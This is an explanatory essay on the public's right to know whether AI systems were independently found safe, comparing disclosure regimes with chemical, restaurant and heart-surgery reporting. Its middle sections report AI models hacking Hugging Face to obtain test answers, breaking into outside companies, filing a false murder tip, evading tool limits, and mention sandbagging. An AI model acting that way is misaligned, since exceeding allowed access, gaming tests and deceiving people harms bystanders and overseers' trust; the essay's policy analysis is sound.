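# The public's right to know whether AI systems have been independently found safe

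## What is the public said to have a right to know?

Supporters of a right to know about AI safety say that when an AI system affects national security, critical infrastructure or daily life, the public is entitled to learn whether someone independent has examined its safety, and what they found. This principle is still debated in AI governance, but US law has applied a similar idea to factories since 1986, requiring them to report the hazardous chemicals they keep and release. The issue became more urgent in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other firms' computers, and the US government finished its rules for examining new models but kept those rules confidential.

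Stated this way, the principle does not specify who must inform the public. The duty could fall on the developer, the company that trains an AI model and decides whether to release it, or on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an army. It could also fall on the evaluator, the person or body that tests the system, or on a government that commissioned the test.

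### Four disclosures in one sentence

People can agree that the public has a right to know whether an AI system has been independently found safe and still disagree about what would satisfy that right. It could require telling the public any of several quite different things: that an assessment took place, what its outcome was, what evidence supported the outcome, or what rules the evaluator followed.

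Suppose a company trains a chatbot called Dosewell, and a pharmacy chain puts it on its website to answer questions about medicines. An outside laboratory asks Dosewell 2,000 questions, and the laboratory's pharmacists judge 40 of the answers, or 2 per cent, to be dangerous. Dosewell passes, because the laboratory's rules require that fewer than 3 per cent of a chatbot's answers be dangerous.

Suppose a notice on the website says that an outside laboratory tested Dosewell in March. That would be true even if Dosewell had failed. If the notice adds that Dosewell passed, customers know that the chatbot met a standard, but not how strict the standard was. If the rules are published too, customers can see the 3 per cent threshold and may well think it too lax for medicines. Only the full results show that the dangerous answers were concentrated in questions about doses for children. These made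 up 200 of the 2,000 questions but produced 31 of the 40 dangerous answers, a failure rate of 15.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent (9 in 1,800) for everyone else. A parent who saw these results would avoid Dosewell, even though the notice truthfully said it had passed.

Whether an assessment happened at all can be news. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. If nobody had reported the refusal, the public could not have told an untested model from one whose results were still pending.

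The public has also received a verdict without the evidence. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, the most capable model the company had released to the public, days after its launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and objected that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) pointed out that there was no neutral way to settle who was right.

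The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks evidence is the most important thing to disclose at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests. A bare "pass" then rests on somebody's private judgement, and Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop from judgements nobody else can inspect. This seems right, but it is also the most demanding reading of the public's right to know, because evidence is the material most likely to contain trade secrets and instructions useful to attackers.

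The broadest coalition has called for disclosure of the rules of review. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump about the voluntary government review of frontier models set up by Executive Order 14409. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but said there was an "unequivocal duty to disclose" the review's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They did not ask for the findings on any particular model. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) gives the practical case for such a limited request: an attacker learns little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes, but the contents of the tests could show which weaknesses go unchecked.

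### What an evaluation does, and who carries it out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly contrasts such models, which perform a broad range of functions, with automated decision systems, which make predictions for a specific purpose such as hiring or health care. Which models count as frontier models changes as developers release better ones, and officials can define the category to suit a purpose. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the US government review covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. The right-to-know principle is broader, since it also includes systems that affect daily life but are not frontier models, such as a program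 that schedules hospital beds.

A safety evaluation is an attempt to find out, before or after release, what harm a system could do and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators may give the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, try to persuade it to do things it normally refuses, or watch for deception. How much they can find depends on their access. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it gave several outside organisations direct access to a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer. The assessors could then spot sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which might not show in the answers alone. Outside experts can also check a developer's method without running the tests themselves, as OpenAI says they did for the launch of its gpt-oss models. The company had deliberately retrained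 a model towards harmful abilities to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve.

An evaluation of this kind shows how a system performed on particular tests under particular conditions. Robert Slone, chief scientist of the commercial testing and certification company UL Solutions, describes the company's job as checking products against defined requirements, and says that the role is "not to declare AI 'safe' in a broad sense". The phrase "found safe" in the principle is therefore shorthand for "found safe enough for a stated use by a stated test".

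An outsider is meant to provide what the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a "second voice" on the developer's claims. How much this adds depends on who the outsider is.

A self-report is a developer's own account of its system's safety. It is usually a system card, a document published alongside a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers know their systems better than anyone and have the most to lose from bad news. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone noticing at the time. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026)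 uses these incidents to argue that no independent institution would have discovered them, or required their disclosure, had the companies kept quiet. Both companies deserve credit for voluntarily publishing facts that embarrassed them, but the public cannot tell from these disclosures how many such facts remain unpublished.

A contractor hired by the developer brings an outside perspective and often real skill, but the developer chooses the contractor and negotiates the terms, which can cover publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A contractor bound by such terms may test rigorously, but the public may still hear only the favorable results.

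An independent assessment here requires an evaluator whom the developer does not control and who can publish unfavourable results. An evaluator paid by the developer may still be independent, since auditors of company accounts also take fees from the firms they examine. Access, funding and the power to publish all affect independence. Freedman and Hadfield name METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing frontier models, among the organisations that already have much of the expertise needed.

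Government evaluators can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators lack, and they don't work for developers. But they answer to politicians and may prefer not to disclose what they find. In the US, this work falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An agency in that position may examine a model independently of its developer without telling the public what it found.

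### From chemical plants to chatbots

The phrase "right to know" comes from the politics of toxic chemicals. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about forty tons of methyl isocyanate, a gas that killed thousands of people by some estimates. The company made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. A week after the disaster, that plant's manager held a press conference to express confidence in its safety record, people and equipment. The following August, a toxic leak from the plant sent 134 local residents for medical treatment.

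Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which brought the phrase into the title of a federal statute. The Act requires plants to report the chemicals they store above certain amounts, accidental releases, and, for many toxic chemicals, how much they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency collects the annual figures in a public inventory. The Act does not limit which chemicals a plant may hold or use. It is an imperfect precedent for the AI principle because it relies on self-reports, backed by fines, and the demand for an independent examiner came from elsewhere.

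In 2022, the White House under President Biden issued its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered automated systems of all kinds. It called for independent evaluation to confirm that a system is safe and effective, with "the results made public whenever possible". It listed researchers, journalists, ethics review boards, inspectors general and third-party auditors as possible evaluators, and said their access should not be revoked without a reasonable and verified justification. It also said developers and deployers should regularly publish plain-language reports that include their test results, error rates, and the procedures and results of independent evaluations.

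One of its examples shows why it calls for outsiders to check AI systems. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study then found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and tired staff with false alarms.

The Blueprint called for nearly everything in the four disclosures. But it had no legal force, and the phrase "whenever possible" did not specify who would decide what was possible.

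Since then, no government or standards body appears to have adopted the principle as stated at the start of this section, though several statements come close. The Group of Seven's guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, as published on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, call for "independent external testing measures" alongside internal ones. A call for outside testing does not give the public a right to read the results. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes independent oversight of highly autonomous systems and honest statements by companies about what their systems can and cannot do, but no duty to publish what the overseers find. The September coalition asked for the rules of the government review but not for its findings.

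The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, uses similar words to make a different demand. It writes that Americans "deserve to know" which values developers build into their models. It is concerned with political slant, which a developer could fully address without anyone testing whether the model is safe.

### A moral claim, a legal entitlement or a policy proposal

"Right" has at least three senses in this debate, and speakers switch between them without saying so. In the moral sense, a right is something people are owed, whatever the law provides. The nonprofit Protect Democracy claims a right of this kind in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, its case for seeing the government's review rules: "We deserve to know what's in the framework." Courts will not enforce such a claim unless the law also supports it.

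A legal entitlement is a right that a person can enforce in court. The Freedom of Information Act, for example, lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to exemptions. Protect Democracy used it to sue several agencies for the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026, but officials later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Act covers only records that an agency already holds, so it cannot make anyone carry out an assessment, and it does not give access to a developer's own files. Some laws elsewhere require developers to publish safety information. No US federal statute gives the public a general right to an independent finding on an AI system.

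The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create such a right, or part of one. It would license Independent Verification Organizations, made up of technical experts from outside the developers, to judge whether a company's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield support the bill, and Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model of oversight. They hope that verification will become a "trusted signal" that someone other than the company has evaluated a system. The public would learn from this signal that an assessment took place and perhaps its result. Dosewell's customers would have had that information, but the parents among them would still not have known about the children's doses.

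## Why should the public be told, and not only the government?

A government could examine every important AI system, make developers fix the faults it found, and publish nothing. Supporters of the right to know therefore have to explain why the public should hear the results as well as benefit from them. Their case, pieced together from several writers, has four premises:

1. People bear risks from AI systems that they did not choose.
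2. People, and the businesses that build on AI models, rely on systems they cannot inspect.
3. Developers have an interest in favourable results.
4. Nobody can check a reviewer who reports to nobody.

Supporters conclude that the public should be told whether an independent evaluator has examined a system and what the evaluator found. They argue that people face risks they did not choose, that people rely on systems they cannot check, and that developers have an interest in calling their own systems safe. These are reasons to want an outside evaluator, but one who reports confidentially might be enough. The case for publication rests on the premise that reviewers also need to be checked, and on the unstated assumption that someone outside government can use the findings.

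### Unchosen risks and closed systems

In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of companies that had not agreed to take part in any test. The Philadelphia police had not agreed to one either. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

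The premise that people bear risks from AI they did not choose holds for bystanders. It is weaker for people who decide to use a chatbot, although patients seldom choose the software their hospital runs. An unchosen risk entitles people to protection, but it entitles them to information only where information helps protect them. Pedestrians at risk from passing lorries, for example, are owed working brakes but not a copy of the brake inspection. The premise therefore does not by itself show that the public should be told.

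Information helps those who must make decisions about a system they cannot examine, such as a pharmacy chain choosing a chatbot or an insurer. Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes such risks hard to insure. A confidential report to the government would not help the insurer or the pharmacy chain. Outside researchers often cannot provide this information either. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that organisations without a relationship with the developers often fail to get full access to models and training data.

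A sceptic can answer that airline passengers cannot inspect aircraft either and are content to let a regulator do it. But passengers know that the regulator exists and can ground a plane, whereas the federal review of AI models that officials were considering when Hatheway wrote, in May 2026, would not necessarily have stopped a release. Large customers can also ask to see test results before signing a contract, so the premise matters most for small businesses and individuals, who lack that leverage.

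### Dependence on self-reports

In their August 2026 commentary in Fortune, Freedman and Hadfield object that the same companies build the models, evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public hears. They write that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that listed companies do not certify their own accounts. The public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

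Their claim that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's break-ins is a little too strong. They themselves report that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity during OpenAI's incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions another incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Victims and outside testers do sometimes catch incidents, but each sees only the intrusion it suffered or the tests it ran.

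A company's interest in favourable results can affect how hard it looks for trouble, when it stops looking and how serious it judges the trouble to be, even if nobody lies. Anthropic was unusually forthcoming in 2026, and even its disclosures show how much depends on these choices.

Anthropic announced the three break-ins by its models on 30 July. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left its cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. To disclose them quickly, it relied on an AI agent's automated search, which missed a set of transcripts.

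Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside testing organisation. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's own staff found it while preparing the material for METR, which suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before the outsider begins work. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity". Readers had to trust both Claude's reading of the transcripts and the company's judgement of severity.

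Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September, less than three weeks after that report. It shut down the automated process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took nine more to tell the police. A law requiring prompt disclosure could have shortened only the nine days. An independent assessment of the company's monitoring might have exposed the weakness that let the tip go unnoticed.

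The tip was one of several cases that the company disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used URL-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

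The company attributed most of this to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It also turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably caught such behaviour.

The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact, but said that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Both judgements are reasonable. Anthropic was comparing the tip with data theft, while the police were thinking of grieving families and of investigators who depend on honest tips. But a developer that reports on its own safety uses its own judgement to decide what to include.

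### Who checks the reviewer?

Anthropic also told the government more than it told the public. It briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency. Its published report did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's residents know about their case because the police issued a statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported. People served by the other agencies do not know that their agencies were involved.

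Anthropic had good reasons for leaving out the names, but the public cannot tell whether the officials who received the full account acted on it. Officials can be overstretched, or too close to the companies they review. Hatheway notes that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and argues that its tests may be rigorous without being independent of industry influence. This worry predates the current administration. In *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy complained that a federal board advising on AI and essential infrastructure included ten AI companies and no utilities.

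Most official reviewers answer to someone. Congressional committees, inspectors general and judges can all examine secret work without publishing it. But these overseers depend heavily on what the agency tells them, and voters cannot judge how well they do the job if they hear nothing about it. That is a good reason to tell the public that a review took place, what standards it used and what the outcome was. It is a weaker reason to publish the technical evidence, which an inspector with a security clearance could check on the public's behalf.

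### Telling only officials and experts

The most developed alternative to publication predates the current dispute. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a system in which developers would send safety information to the people best able to act on it, and the general public would not be among them. Different recipients would see different things:

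| Information | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| How developers train their models, and how customers use or may use them | Government only |
| Risk assessments, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards and internal risk management | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |

Developers would receive information only if they also contributed some. The government would know which company had reported an incident, but competitors might see a version of the report without the name.

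One argument for telling only the government is that publication can be dangerous. The proposal's list of reportable information includes evidence that a model can explain how to acquire or make a pandemic pathogen, and publishing the details could help an attacker choose a model. A biosecurity official who reads the same evidence can also order more tests or propose new rules, which most citizens cannot do. The most important argument may be that confidentiality encourages candour. Developers fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some from testing rigorously. Some defenders of confidential audits add that evaluators get more access if they agree to limit what they publish.

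These are good reasons to keep some details from the public, but much weaker reasons to hide that an assessment took place or its general result. Disclosing that a model failed a biosecurity test, without the questions or answers, gives an attacker little help, although it could point to a model worth attacking if that model were already on sale.

Kolt and colleagues also want the government bodies involved to have technical competence, legal authority, secure systems and independence, and they list misreporting and weak institutions among the obstacles. If an agency lacks the staff to read what it receives, a confidential system can fail without anyone outside noticing. Hadfield co-wrote both the 2024 proposal and the 2026 commentary. The two can be consistent, because officials could receive the details while the public is told whether a system was found safe.

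Not every citizen has to interpret a technical report. America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* suggests that child-safety groups could turn published results into guidance for parents, as they do with film ratings. Journalists, insurers and academic researchers could do similar work for other readers. This is the best support for assuming that the public can use a finding, since only some people need the skill and motive to interpret it.

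### Leaving it to customers and courts

Another view is that neither officials nor the public need a safety report, because a company that sells a dangerous product will lose customers and pay damages. Nobody then has to define "safe" in advance for a technology that changes every few months. Courts can also make companies disclose more than any voluntary report would contain. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and the company did nothing further about them. The public learned about the flags because the family's lawyers had obtained that information.

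But the information came out only after a death. The America First Policy Institute wants disclosure because it favours markets and courts over government control of AI. Customers cannot switch to a safer product if they cannot tell which one is safer. It argues that courts could compare a defendant's precautions with those of other developers if all of them had published their safeguards, test results and incidents. A developer that fell below the normal standard would then be easier to hold liable, and others would have a reason to improve before anyone sued.

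Liability also requires a victim who knows what happened. Customers and courts can do a great deal about harms that people notice and can trace. But the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had sent them a false tip, which went to a spam folder, until Anthropic told them. They had no reason to suspect a particular company, and they were not Anthropic's customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

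### The danger of false confidence

A public verdict could also harm people by reassuring them too much. Dosewell, the imaginary pharmacy chatbot, passed its test even though it was unreliable on children's doses. A parent who would have double-checked a dose might not do so after reading that an independent laboratory had passed the chatbot. The problem is worse for frontier models, because evaluators have no settled way to measure some of the most serious risks.

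Supporters sometimes invite this objection by presenting independent testing as a way to build trust. Hatheway cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build confidence. But people would be better off staying wary if the evaluation is poor.

The usual reply is that when no findings are published, people still see the developer's advertising and self-reports, and many will assume that someone must have checked a product used by millions. A published finding can correct that impression, particularly if the result is bad or if no assessment took place. This reply works well for a finding that says what the evaluator did not test or where Dosewell fails. The objection is still strong against publishing a bare pass, such as a badge that says "independently verified",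 because most people will never look up the details.

### Agreement across parties, and what it covers

Support for disclosure extends well beyond the advocates of AI regulation. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative group, wants Congress to require four kinds of publication from developers:

- a specification of the model's intended values and behaviour, including training objectives and known limitations;
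- a safety plan that sets out the risks the company has identified and what it has done about them;
- the methods and results of its evaluations, including tests for political neutrality and child safety;
- information about serious safety and security incidents, without trade secrets.

It would also protect employees who report violations. As evidence of political slant, the institute cites a study in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left on political tests, and an incident in 2024 when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The institute wants the public to know which values a developer chose for its model, so that people who dislike them can use something else, but it does not want the government to decide what those values should be.

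The institute would have developers publish a good deal of evidence but, unlike Freedman and Hadfield, does not ask for an outside examiner. Freedman and Hadfield put less weight on what evidence the public would see. A politician could satisfy one side while giving the other very little. The right to know, as its supporters describe it, requires both an outside examiner and evidence the public can see.

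Polls also show broad support, although many are about who should test AI and not who should see the results. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed US adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025. Eighty per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. This result is useful because the question included a drawback, which makes automatic agreement less likely. Majorities also favoured testing by independent experts.

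In a poll of Republican voters released by Americans for Responsible Innovation in May 2026, 71 per cent preferred mandatory AI testing, 17 per cent said companies should test voluntarily, and 12 per cent would release the technology without prior testing (The Hill, *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing*, 2026). The next month, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters favoured required over voluntary pre-release review by nearly three to one. Its questionnaire described a fairly narrow review, in which government experts would test the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A respondent could support this testing and still expect the results to stay secret.

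Voters in politically competitive areas overwhelmingly favoured a government-designed safety test and a new federal agency for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

The most direct evidence on publication comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a 2026 poll of US adults. Eighty-nine per cent favoured requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, 55 per cent strongly. On a separate question, 89 per cent also favoured requiring independent, third-party review of such systems before deployment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 78 per cent supported both requirements. Strong support for disclosure was more common among people aged 65 and over (63 per cent) than among those under 30 (47 per cent).

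The respondents also distrusted rules written by the industry. Forty-three per cent told Verasight that such rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent that they were mainly designed to protect the public. These figures suggest that a politician would risk little by supporting publication in general. They do not show how much of a report on a model's biological abilities respondents would be content to leave to officials.

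## Has publishing safety findings worked in other industries?

Publishing safety findings can make people safer in two ways. First, readers can choose differently. A pharmacy chain that saw Dosewell's results on children's doses could buy another chatbot. Second, the assessed party can improve because it expects others to see the results. Dosewell's developer, for example, might correct the children's doses before the laboratory arrived. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of hospital reporting, adds that professional pride can motivate improvement alongside fear for one's reputation. Doctors who learn that their results are poor may want to do better even if no patient leaves.

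Researchers have studied the effects of publishing safety findings about chemical plants, restaurants and heart surgeons. Publication often changed the behavior of those assessed. The evidence that it made people safer is weaker, and in two US states it may have harmed the sickest heart patients.

### Toxic releases

The 1986 right-to-know law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of releases of listed toxic chemicals. In 1988, the second year of reporting, more than 22,000 facilities reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds (about 2.3 million tonnes), according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*. The Environmental Protection Agency later announced that releases had fallen by about 54.5 per cent from 1988 to 2001 (EPA, 2003). Since the law sets no limit on releases, publicity looks like the cause of the decrease.

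The register kept changing, so the 54.5 per cent figure is easy to misread. According to the same announcement, the fall in 2001 alone was 15.5 per cent, or 1.05 billion pounds, which implies a total of about 6.8 billion pounds in 2000, more than plants reported in 1988. The 54.5 per cent must therefore describe a narrower set of chemicals or industries than the full register of 2001.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, notes that in 1995 the EPA doubled the list of chemicals businesses had to report, from about 300 to more than 600, and also changed which businesses had to report. It says releases of the original chemicals had fallen by 42 per cent since 1988. Adding chemicals or businesses can make releases appear to rise. EPA (2024) reported a 1 per cent increase in releases in 2022 and attributed it to natural gas processors, many of which were reporting for the first time.

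Plants supply the figures themselves, so a reported fall can come from a new way of estimating releases. It can also come from lower production, since a factory that makes half as much paint releases less solvent even if its process is no cleaner. The Hampshire Research Institute surveyed facilities by telephone to investigate these doubts. Its results appeared in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), which attributed part of the reductions to changes in plant operations and production levels.

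Even a real fall may have had other causes. The Mackinac Center attributes it mostly to productivity gains and better technology, which companies might have pursued anyway. Researchers would normally compare plants that had to report with similar plants that did not, or with the same plants before the law. But the law took effect nationwide at once, and nobody had comparable national figures from before it. The register probably pushed some companies to cut their releases, but its totals cannot show how many.

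### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles offers a better test, because inspectors were already scoring restaurants before the public could see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards. From January 1998, inspectors issued a card for the restaurant's window after each visit: A for 90 points or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Each city could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card.

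*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) examined every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, together with revenue from tax records. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent for restaurants with an A and by 0.7 per cent for those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent for those with a C. Customers were choosing differently, which gave restaurants a reason to clean up, and average inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent.

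Scores rose almost as much, by 3.25 points, where restaurants could choose whether to display the card. This might mean a standard card matters more than a legal duty to show it. But Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory display, which most cities adopted within the year.

Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner, since inspectors may have become more generous once a B could cost a restaurant money. Scores can also rise because the scoring rules change, as they did in July 1997, months before the cards were introduced. That change raised the average by 8.1 points, nearly twice the estimated effect of the cards. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors cannot influence. They concluded that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20 per cent.

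In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world that had adopted restaurant grading since that finding was published. Officials or commentators had cited the reported effect on illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified. Ho and colleagues had relied on the finding themselves when they planned a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, but it did not hold up when they examined it more closely.

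They extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which far outnumber hospital admissions. The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state and was already subsiding when the grade cards arrived. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers had responded with testing and vaccination. Between 1997 and 1999, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

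Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which was largely unaffected by the outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the same statistical model to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, yet the model estimated an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They reported that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced relative to central and northern California, but agreed that it was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that this might be because the cards also had benefits in neighbouring counties. This would require the cards to have worked about as well in Orange County,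 where no restaurant displayed one, as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues tested for such effects and found nothing significant.

The cards may still have protected some people. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so the numbers fluctuate, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier summary that improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not examine the findings on scores and revenue. The evidence that the cards changed how customers and restaurants behaved therefore still stands, but the effect on health is unproven.

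Grades also depend on the people who award them. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in the design and practice of grading. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, this research found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

How findings are presented matters too. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores to people looking for somewhere to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A warning shown only for restaurants with poor hygiene reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

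### Death rates of heart surgeons

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

The early results seemed excellent. According to the studies that Campanella and colleagues reviewed, New York's adjusted death rate for the operation fell by 41 per cent. In the hospitals that started with the highest death rates, the rate fell from 7.12 to 2.77 per cent in four years.

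But surgeons can also lower their death rates by turning away the patients most likely to die. Adjusting for patients' risk only partly prevents this, because surgeons know more about their patients than the state does. For example, the state may record only that a patient has diabetes, while the surgeon can see how severe it is. A surgeon who avoids the severe cases will appear to have improved.

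*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for signs of this by comparing elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. It covered people who had bypass operations and everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, nearly 1.8 million patients. Because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack, the heart attack group included people they might have turned away for surgery.

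After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. All of the increase in bypasses was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, became less likely to receive angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries.

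The sicker patients then did worse. They had more repeat heart attacks, and their readmission rate for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, a large increase given that the average for all heart attack patients was 9.4 per cent. One version of the analysis found more deaths among them, while another found no significant difference. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had left patients worse off overall.

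Among patients who had bypasses, the only group earlier studies had looked at, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The published measure was improving while sicker heart patients were doing worse.

The report cards also did some good. Severely ill patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which suggests that publication helped to match difficult cases with better care. Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after publication began, too little to show whether weak surgeons would eventually improve or stop operating. But a survey they cite supports the finding that surgeons avoided risky patients. In it, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, still find modest improvements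 in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk cases.

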